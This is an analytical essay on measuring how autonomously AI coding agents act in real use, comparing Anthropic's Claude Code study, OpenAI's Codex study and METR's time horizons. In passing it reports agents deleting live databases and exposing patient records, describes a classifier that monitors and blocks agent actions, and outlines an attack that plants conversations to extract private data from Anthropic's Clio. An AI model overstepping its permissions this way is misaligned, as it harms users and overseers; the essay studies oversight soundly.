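# Who could track autonomy in AI products: developers, government institutes or independent indexes

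## What tracking autonomy requires

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. An agent with access to a calendar, for example, can move a meeting rather than just explain how to move it. Companies now sell agents for programming, web browsing and office work, and some of them run for hours on a single request. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human direction or approval. Whether autonomy is rising, and in what kinds of work, matters because an agent's mistakes take effect directly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Several organisations measure part of the trend, but no one is clearly responsible for measuring all of it.

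An ordinary coding task shows what can be measured. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes. A programmer describes the fault in one sentence to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent searches the shop's code, opens two files and rewrites a few lines. It runs the shop's automatic tests, finds that one fails, corrects its edit and runs the tests again. Then it uploads the repaired code to the team's shared server. Each search, edit, test run and upload is a tool call, a single request by the model to use a tool. A turn starts with the programmer's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the programmer interrupts it.

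A setting determines how many of these steps a human approves. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the programmer would face about five permission requests: two edits, two test runs and the upload. Another mode accepts file edits automatically, which would leave three requests. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the human's place and blocks any that go beyond what the programmer asked for. If it blocks none of these steps, the programmer has nothing to approve. A further mode skips nearly all checks. Auto-approve is the general name for a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission each time.

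The number of human decisions falls from five to zero even though the model, the bug and the repair stay the same, so autonomy cannot be a property of the model alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. A longer list of tools does not make an agent more autonomous either. K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and so has high autonomy despite being able to do very little.

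### Capability, permission and exercised autonomy

People who discuss agents often conflate what a model can do in a test (capability), what a product's settings allow (permission) and how independently agents act in real use (exercised autonomy). Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

The best-known capability measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times.

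The hours in that figure measure how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not the length of time agents can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic points out that METR's setting also has no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in practice users interrupt the agent and the agent pauses to ask questions. A model with a time horizon of many hours may never act alone for more than a minute or two in a product that asks the user before every edit.

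Settings are easier to learn about than behaviour because companies document them, but a setting only determines what may happen. A programmer in auto mode may watch every line and stop the agent twice, while one in Manual mode may click "yes" without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that 25.2% of survey respondents felt their attention was limited or had declined over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped paying much attention once the requests became familiar. These are self-reports, and people often don't notice when they have stopped paying attention, so the true share could well be higher.

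This makes a simple count of approvals a bad measure of human control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also tracking how long users spend on each review, because if that time drops while the approval rate stays constant, users may be reviewing less attentively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that humans cannot approve each action once chains of actions get long and complex, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. An agent that asks once, before the single step that matters, may be under better control than one that asks forty times. A tracker therefore needs records from real use that show what users did and roughly when.

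### Five levels of autonomy

The most common scale in this field comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It builds on older scales of automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user. In their example, a user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The request, the model and the tools stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

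| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user looks for reports and data; the agent suggests search queries and completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
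| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments on the plan and the references but cannot take control of the work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers and consequential actions | The user supplies a password and confirms a report format that the agent picked |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can watch or switch it off | The user receives a finished report and can read the activity log |

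The line between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is the subtle one. A level 3 agent asks the user what a report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

The scale gives different trackers a shared vocabulary, but it fits some products badly. In the discount bug example, the agent in Manual mode does all of the planning, as at level 4, yet it needs the user's consent for almost every action, which is closer to level 1. The scale combines planning and approval in one measure, but coding agents separate the two. Feng and colleagues also define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, so a level describes a product as built. In use, the same product can run at level 2 for a cautious user and at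 level 4 for an impatient one.

Neither of the essay's two proposals for applying the scale would show how autonomously an agent works in practice. One is an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body such as a government institute or a nonprofit confirms that an agent operates at a given level and no higher. A new tool or working environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. The certificate would not show how close users come to the certified level. The other proposal is an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement level by level until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that passes unaided counts as level 5, even if its product asks the user for permission at every step, so the procedure is closer to a capability test than the essay's own definition of autonomy would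 suggest.

### From a snapshot to a trend

One careful measurement is enough for a snapshot, but a trend requires repeating that measurement on a comparable population, with the terms defined the same way each time.

Two trackers could both report "level 3" and mean different things if they use different frameworks. *Levels of AGI*, an earlier framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also has a "consultant" and a "collaborator" among its levels of autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that framework puts the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3. The table above has them in the reverse order because its terms describe the user's role, not the AI's.

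Trackers also have to account for changes in the products they measure. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Auto mode came later, and Anthropic's launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gave developers a command to turn it on. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal, though organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual. A change like this will raise the share of sessions that run without human approval even if users are no more trusting than before. A tracker must also decide whether to count auto mode sessions as auto-approved, since nobody approves the individual steps but a classifier checks many of them. Either choice is defensible, but changing it partway through would make earlier and later figures impossible to compare.

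METR has had similar trouble measuring capabilities. Revising its tasks showed METR (2026) how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. It later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier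 than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Tracking autonomy also requires accounting for changes in who uses the product. Suppose that a product has 1,000 users, who let the agent run without asking in 40% of their sessions. A year later, each of them does so in 45%, but 1,000 newcomers have joined who do so in 25%. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the overall share has fallen from 40% to 35%, although none of the original users became more cautious. The tracker can avoid this problem by following a fixed group of users or by reporting newcomers and existing users separately. Both methods require knowing how long each user has used the product.

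Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's figures. In Claude Code, the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A study that ended in early January would have shown only the increase. Anthropic suspects that a doubling of the user base played a part, along with people returning from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

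### Four tests and the candidates

Any body that might track autonomy faces the same four tests. The first is access: whether it can see what agents did and what their users allowed, or only what companies choose to publish. Another is independence: whether it could publish a finding that the companies concerned would rather keep quiet.

Access alone does not make an assessment independent, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR had deep access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose the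 fact that redactions had been made, which has some value, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

A tracker needs to do its work without exposing what particular people and businesses do with their agents. A coding agent's records can contain details of a company's unreleased product, and a medical agent's can contain information about patients. But a tracker that protects privacy by publishing only large groups of similar actions will miss what a handful of customers are doing, and the most autonomous uses may start with those customers.

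Continuity means repeating the same measurement in the same way next year. An organization may intend to do this but not manage to. METR, for example, tells readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record, because its capacity is limited and it sometimes skips models.

The candidates hold different kinds of evidence. AI developers have usage telemetry, the records a product automatically sends its operator about how it is used. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and OpenAI has studied its own coding agent, Codex. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate models directly. Stein, at the UK institute, has also catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use. Academic indexes record the same types of information about many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does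 this for 30 agents that reach at least level 2 on the scale above. Intergovernmental assessments compile published evidence for many countries. Two older systems outside AI offer a comparison. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and pilots and other aviation staff report safety incidents in confidence.

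## Anthropic's study of Claude Code and its API

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the fullest public account of agent use based on a developer's own records. It combines data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Claude, the model it runs on, so it can follow a session from the first message to the last edit. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's models. For example, a firm that builds a customer service agent on Claude runs the agent itself and calls the API whenever it needs the model to choose the next step.

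Anthropic sees much less of these agents than of its own. Suppose the online shop with the faulty discount codes also has an agent that handles complaints. When a customer reports a wrong total, the agent looks up the order, issues a refund and sends an apology. Anthropic receives these steps as separate requests. Each request contains the instructions and conversation history that the shop's software included, so a single one can reveal a good deal. But Anthropic cannot reliably link requests into sessions, so it cannot measure how long the agent worked or how often someone at the shop stepped in. For the API, it therefore analysed 998,481 randomly selected tool calls individually. Its figures for turn length, auto-approval and interruptions cover only Claude Code.

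Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If a coding agent makes 90 calls per job and a booking agent makes 10, and each does 100 jobs, coding accounts for half of the jobs but 90% of the calls. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but its share of agent jobs may well be lower, because coding agents edit files repeatedly.

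Anthropic's result on access, the first of the four tests, is mixed. It has about as good a view of its own product as a tracker could hope for, but only a partial view of its customers' agents and none of agents that run on other developers' models.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's researchers produced these figures with a privacy-preserving tool, Clio, rather than by reading users' sessions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the tool in *Clio* (2024), and Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It would process the repair of the discount bug roughly as follows.

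1. A model reads the session and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "fix a pricing fault in an online shop", without the shop's name. Ordinary software computes simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the answers whose numbers lie close together. The repair joins a cluster of other payment faults.
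3. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks these descriptions and removes any cluster that still gives private information away.

The analyst sees only each cluster's title, description and count. In the API part of the February study, the records were tool calls instead of conversations. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic published each cluster's average scores.

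Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This result is only weak evidence that autonomy scores are accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures come from questions about a conversation's topic, and that the 2024 work did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour. Scoring how independently an agent acts requires that kind of judgement. For the February study, Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where it could.

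### What Clio protects and what it hides

In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the clusters that reached the analyst. Outsiders have since tested the protections, with different results. Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish in August 2026. The group could not, but it linked one cluster to a popular open source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a stronger attack, in which an adversary plants their own conversations among those Clio analyses. On a local copy of Clio, with invented medical chats as targets, the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false hits.

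Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult for what it would yield, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues object that privacy then depends on how impractical it is to insert enough conversations. In their larger tests, with 100,000 chats, the attack stayed precise but worked on fewer targets. This result gives Anthropic's position some support but is far from guaranteeing privacy. The leaks came through the written descriptions, so a tracker of autonomy could also avoid much of the danger by reporting turn lengths and approval rates for a large population, which would expose far less about any one person.

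The protections can hide unusual autonomy. If one hospital group let an agent change prescriptions overnight, the agent might make 10,000 tool calls a week, but Clio would drop the cluster because all the calls came from one customer. Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis does not show tasks that only a few customers perform. It may miss more tasks in future, because Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in response to the Imperial College audit.

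Averaging also hides cases within the clusters that remain. If 198 of a cluster's 200 calls score 1 for risk and two score 10, the cluster's average is 1.09, so it looks as harmless as the clusters around it.

Researchers also can't look inside a puzzling cluster. Anthropic withheld one question from the results it gave researchers at Oxford, because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Simply asking for a critique can also produce misleading results, because Claude will find something to criticise even in a conversation where the model behaved well. Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters, so a cluster may grow from one year to the next without any change in use.

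Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes in safety investigations, and that authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and manually review flagged conversations. The company can therefore investigate some rare cases that its published research leaves out, but the public can't learn from that research how many there are.

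### Turn length in Claude Code

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and over several months it moved only between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th also stayed fairly stable. The headline change was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

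A later Anthropic study found about four turns in a typical Claude Code session, so if the very long turns are spread evenly, roughly one session in 250 contains one. Anthropic watches these turns because the most ambitious uses show up there first, which seems right. But a measure based on so few turns can change for reasons that have little to do with trust in the agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry from companies, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Anthropic also measures elapsed time, so a wait like that would lengthen a turn in its figures too. Conversely, a faster model or an agent that splits work among several helpers finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

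Anthropic concludes that better models cannot fully explain the rise, because turn length grew smoothly across model releases, with no jump at each launch. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder work, and the product itself improved. This is plausible, but the smooth growth is weak evidence for it. People take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so an improvement in capability could also produce a gradual rise.

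The other inference is that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic compares the longest turns in its study with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It also warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. This weakens the inference, because a model that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would produce the same two figures without any overhang.

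Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees were giving the agent more autonomy as its results improved. But they work for the company that makes it, so they may not resemble its customers.

### Approvals and interruptions

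People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, and adds that some of the increase may come from people changing a default they never liked.

This curve may also mix people who changed their habits with people who were always going to be enthusiasts. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared would have taken about five a day. Programmers who tried the agent and did not trust it had probably stopped long before that. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate changes in habit from differences between users.

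Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent: new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting only partly fit that account. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and stopping an agent because it has frozen is hardly evidence of careful oversight. In 7% the user had received enough help and wanted to continue alone.

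It is also unclear whether the extra interruptions make up for the approvals people no longer give. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. If the other 7% were spread at random, a turn with two prompts would have at least one refusal about 14% of the time, which is more often than experienced users interrupt. The comparison is rough, since many turns have no prompts and some refusals are mistakes. Still, a user who switches from answering prompts to interrupting may well reject the agent's actions less often.

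Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic found that it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval before an action made up 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions and considers this a safety property, but acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments. The number of pauses doesn't show whether they came before the actions that mattered.

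### Human involvement in API calls

For the API, Claude had to infer the human's role from whatever context came with each tool call. It classified 73% of calls as having a person involved in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. It classified 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

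Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Staff checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. This can happen with an agent that moderates online comments, because its records are full of text written by people who are not directing it. Claude can also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work afterwards in a system that Anthropic cannot see. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on what Claude could have detected from the records, and the true share of supervised actions could be higher or lower.

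The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million calls, and the sample is only part of Anthropic's traffic. However, some of the calls may not have been real actions. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. It cannot check the second explanation because it does not know how experienced the people behind API requests are.

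Autonomy and risk were also only loosely related across the clusters. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic left the scoring to Claude's general judgement and did not define each point on the scale, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing clusters. A newer version of Claude might score the same calls differently, so anyone tracking a trend would have to rescore old calls with the new model.

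### A falling average can hide rising autonomy

Apart from the figures on Anthropic's own staff, only the turn lengths in the February study show a trend over calendar time. The rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% compares users with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show how the overall rate in Claude Code changed over time.

As the previous section showed, newcomers can pull an average down even when nobody becomes more cautious. Another invented example, with numbers close to Anthropic's, shows how a tracker can correct for this. Suppose veterans auto-approve 40% of their sessions and newcomers 20%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions, so the overall rate is 30%. A year later, veterans have become more trusting and auto-approve 48%, while newcomers still auto-approve 20%. But the product has grown quickly, and veterans now account for only a quarter of sessions,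 so the overall rate has fallen to 27%.

A statistician can remove the effect of growth by keeping the original half-and-half mix. The rate then rises from 30% to 34%. The 27% measures how much of the product's work now runs without approval, which matters for the total risk. The 34% shows whether people with a given amount of experience are handing over more control. A tracker should publish both, along with the size of each group. Anthropic has the records to do this for Claude Code but not for the API, where it can't measure how long anyone has been a user.

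Turns could also get longer because the kind of work changes, without anyone trusting the agent more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, including deployment and monitoring, grew from 14% to 21%. Deployment and monitoring involve more waiting than a quick repair does.

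### Later studies used other measures

In February, Anthropic said it planned to extend its analysis over time. Its June study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, more than enough to update the earlier figures, but it measured different things. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by the agent, compared with about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 in expert sessions.

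These are arguably better measures of autonomy than turn length, because a slow test suite does not inflate them and they distinguish an agent that picks the goal from one that picks the commands. Anthropic presents them as complements to the February measures. But they are averages over seven months, so they can't show whether the longest turns started getting longer again after the dip in early 2026. Anthropic does not seem to have published its customers' turn lengths, auto-approve rates or interruption rates since February.

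The June study also left out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no one is at the keyboard. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity and says measuring it is a priority. The February figures for Claude Code likewise cover interactive sessions. An agent that runs every night on a timer is more autonomous than almost anything in either dataset.

Product changes have made the original auto-approve measure hard to repeat. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, five weeks after the study. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. To continue the series, Anthropic would have to report sessions in auto mode separately from those that skip the checks altogether.

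Following the same people over time is the cleanest way to deal with a changing user mix, but it can also conflict with privacy. When Anthropic opened Clio to outside researchers in 2026, it drew a separate random sample for each study. It argues that combining several studies is therefore not an effective way to identify anyone, and says it would revisit this argument if it ever supported research that tracks users over time.

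### Anthropic chose the measures

Anthropic decided what to count, how to define it and which result to lead with. It led with the finding that Claude Code is working autonomously for longer, though the same data also showed that the typical turn had hardly changed in length. Both findings are true and appear in the full study, but most people who cite it will know only the one Anthropic chose as its headline.

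Anthropic also argued that it is too early to mandate specific ways of supervising agents, and that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells a product that such a rule would make slower to use. The argument may still be right, and the Singapore Consensus makes a similar one. But the February study could not establish it, because Anthropic measured how often people stepped in, not how many harmful actions they missed. A proper test would compare the rate of serious mistakes in similar sessions with and without step-by-step approval.

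To its credit, Anthropic published a good deal of evidence that weakens its own account, including the decline after January and its classifier's tendency to report human involvement where there was none. It did not have to publish anything. Tamkin and colleagues list competitive pressure among the reasons developers keep usage data private, even when releasing it would serve the public. The same pressure could lead a developer to end a voluntary series at any time.

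*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot that is Anthropic's most serious attempt to give outsiders a say in this research. In 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions and ran them through Clio on about 250,000 conversations each, without seeing the raw conversations. Their contracts let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review their work only for user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. This is a real gain in independence, although Anthropic chose partners it already knew and kept the final decision on what data to share.

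The pilot also covered a narrower population than the February study, because it excluded the API and business customers. The Stanford group came closest to studying autonomy. It found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, but those conversations were in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, rather than Claude Code. METR did study Claude Code, but it looked at how much time the agent saves. None of the three groups tried to recompute turn lengths or approval rates, which would have been the most direct check on Anthropic's figures.

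## OpenAI's study of Codex, and outside checks on developers' figures

Another developer's data could serve as a partial check on Anthropic's figures. In June 2026, OpenAI published a usage study of Codex, its coding agent, which competes with Claude Code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, and that individual users were giving it much larger jobs. The study can neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude Code is working alone for longer, because OpenAI measured different things.

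### Three populations and an automated pipeline

Johnston and colleagues divide Codex users into three groups: individuals on personal plans, members of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. The groups differ so much that a single average would describe none of them. Over the study's last 28 days, fewer than 1% of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and nearly all of OpenAI's workers. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusual workplace, because its staff know the models well and can use as much AI as they like. They present its use of Codex as a view of what use elsewhere may look like in future, but this is a forecast.

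A model sorted each request into a fixed list of categories, such as bug fixing or scheduling, and the researchers worked with the totals without reading users' messages. OpenAI's fixed list is better for tracking change over time than Clio, which forms new categories on every run, but kinds of work that nobody thought to list will be slow to show up. The totals also contain no free text that could leak private details. OpenAI took similar care with job titles, printing one only if it appeared in at least two outside organisations or among its own staff.

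### Estimating how long a person would take

To gauge the size of the jobs people hand over to Codex, the study used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need for each request without AI. OpenAI instructed the model to ignore waiting time, approvals and the agent's own running time. The estimates cover a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company train models on their data. This part of the study does not cover organisations, where Codex use is much more common.

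| Estimated human time | Users with at least one such request, December 2025 | Users with at least one such request, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | not given in the text | 80.6% |
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

To test the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. They tended to be longer than the real times, which is unsurprising given how fast those solvers are. The test shows that the model can distinguish easy problems from hard ones. It is much weaker evidence that the model can identify eight hours of work in an untidy real project, where estimating six hours of work as nine would move a user over the highest threshold. OpenAI's public summary, *How agents are transforming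 work* (2026), calls the estimates "directional rather than exact" in a footnote.

The trend may also reflect more frequent use of Codex, because a user needs only one large request in a month to count. Suppose every request has the same, unchanging chance of exceeding an hour. The one-hour share would still rise from 35.4% to 70.2% if each user made about 2.8 times as many requests, which is quite possible for a new product. Explaining the rise in the eight-hour share this way would require a fourteenfold increase in requests, which is hard to believe. People are probably asking for bigger jobs, and the eight-hour figures are the better evidence for this, despite the model's likely errors at that length.

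A bigger job is not necessarily more autonomous. A programmer might ask Codex to rebuild an online shop's checkout, which could take a person two days, and then approve every edit. The request would count as a large job even if the agent failed. Users tend to start with the largest request and then refine the result. The first turn in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. That pattern fits both users who supervise the job closely after delegating it and users who only make a few late corrections.

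### Several agents at once

The number of agents a person runs at once is more revealing, because nobody can closely watch three. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at some point in a week. Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% ran five or more, and only 10.7% never ran two at once, compared with roughly two-thirds of users outside the company.

The study counts two agents as simultaneous if their turns overlap by more than 30 seconds, so a person who starts a second job while the first is finishing will count as running two. This is a low bar for two agents, but it would be hard to reach five by accident. The detailed breakdown covers only one week in June.

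OpenAI does have a trend for running time, which it measured by adding up how long each user's agents were active in a day, including agents that ran in parallel. On 11 June the median OpenAI worker had 2.5 hours of agent activity, while workers at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since early April. At the same percentile, running time rose by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals. These increases show that heavy users are getting more work from their agents, but they could come from more agents, more turns or longer turns. Only longer turns would match what Anthropic reported.

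### Why the figures do not combine

The companies' main measures give very different results for the discount bug. Suppose an agent repairs it in four minutes, and an experienced programmer would have needed 40. Anthropic's method records a four-minute turn. OpenAI's method records a user who has made a request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. If next year's model works twice as fast, Anthropic's figure falls to two minutes while OpenAI's stays the same. If the user splits the job into two equal requests, each would take a person about 20 minutes, so the user no longer passes OpenAI's threshold, even though the agent has done the same repair.

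| | Anthropic's turn lengths | OpenAI's task estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time the agent took | Time a person would have needed |
| Source of the number | A clock | A model's estimate |
| What is counted | Turns | Users with at least one large request in a month |
| Product | Claude Code | Codex |
| People covered | Users in interactive sessions | A sample of individuals who allow training on their data |

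OpenAI's daily running time seems closer to Anthropic's measure because both measure time, but a daily total of 71 hours could mean six agents working for almost 12 hours each or 284 turns of 15 minutes. OpenAI also leaves out any gap of more than 30 minutes, because the agent is often waiting for the user, whereas Anthropic measures elapsed time. A 40-minute wait for an automated test would therefore add 40 minutes to a turn in Anthropic's measure and nothing to OpenAI's daily total.

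A shared metric could start from turn length. The companies would have to agree on when a turn starts and stops, which pauses to remove, and whether to count turns in which the model only talks. That last choice matters a lot because only 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool in the week before 11 June. The companies would also need to publish the same percentiles for the same kinds of user, with separate figures for each permission setting and for runs that no person starts. OpenAI's running times and Anthropic's turn lengths both leave out runs that a script launches.

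When a model judges the sessions, both companies would need to use the same model and instructions. OpenAI has made this easier by publishing the instructions for its time estimates. As a first step, each company could run its own classifier on the same sessions, perhaps from SWE-chat, a dataset cited by Johnston and colleagues of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The results would show how much of any gap between the companies comes from how they measure.

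In OpenAI's study, Johnston and colleagues measure output, task size, running time, parallel agents and the reuse of saved instructions, but not how often users approved an action or stopped the agent. The study's data therefore cannot be used to test Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions less often and interrupt more often.

### Who wrote and reviewed the study

The academics on the author list, from Columbia, Wharton and Duke, all list OpenAI as an affiliation too, so their involvement may not amount to an outside check. According to the acknowledgements, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. The acknowledgements also list four people who reviewed the paper, including Sarah Friar, who joined OpenAI as its chief financial officer in 2024. The acknowledgements do not specify what the reviewers could change.

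None of this means the figures are wrong. A contract may have been the only practical way for a professor to get access to the data, and the paper discloses the payments, prints its instructions and warns that OpenAI's workforce is unusual. But the company chose the questions, employed or paid everyone who answered them and had its finance chief review the result. It also sells Codex, and a finding that customers trust it with ever larger jobs is good advertising. The public summary concludes that the patterns it describes are likely to be "what the future of work looks like". An independent author might have given more space to the two-thirds of outside users who never run two agents at once.

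### What weekend spending can show

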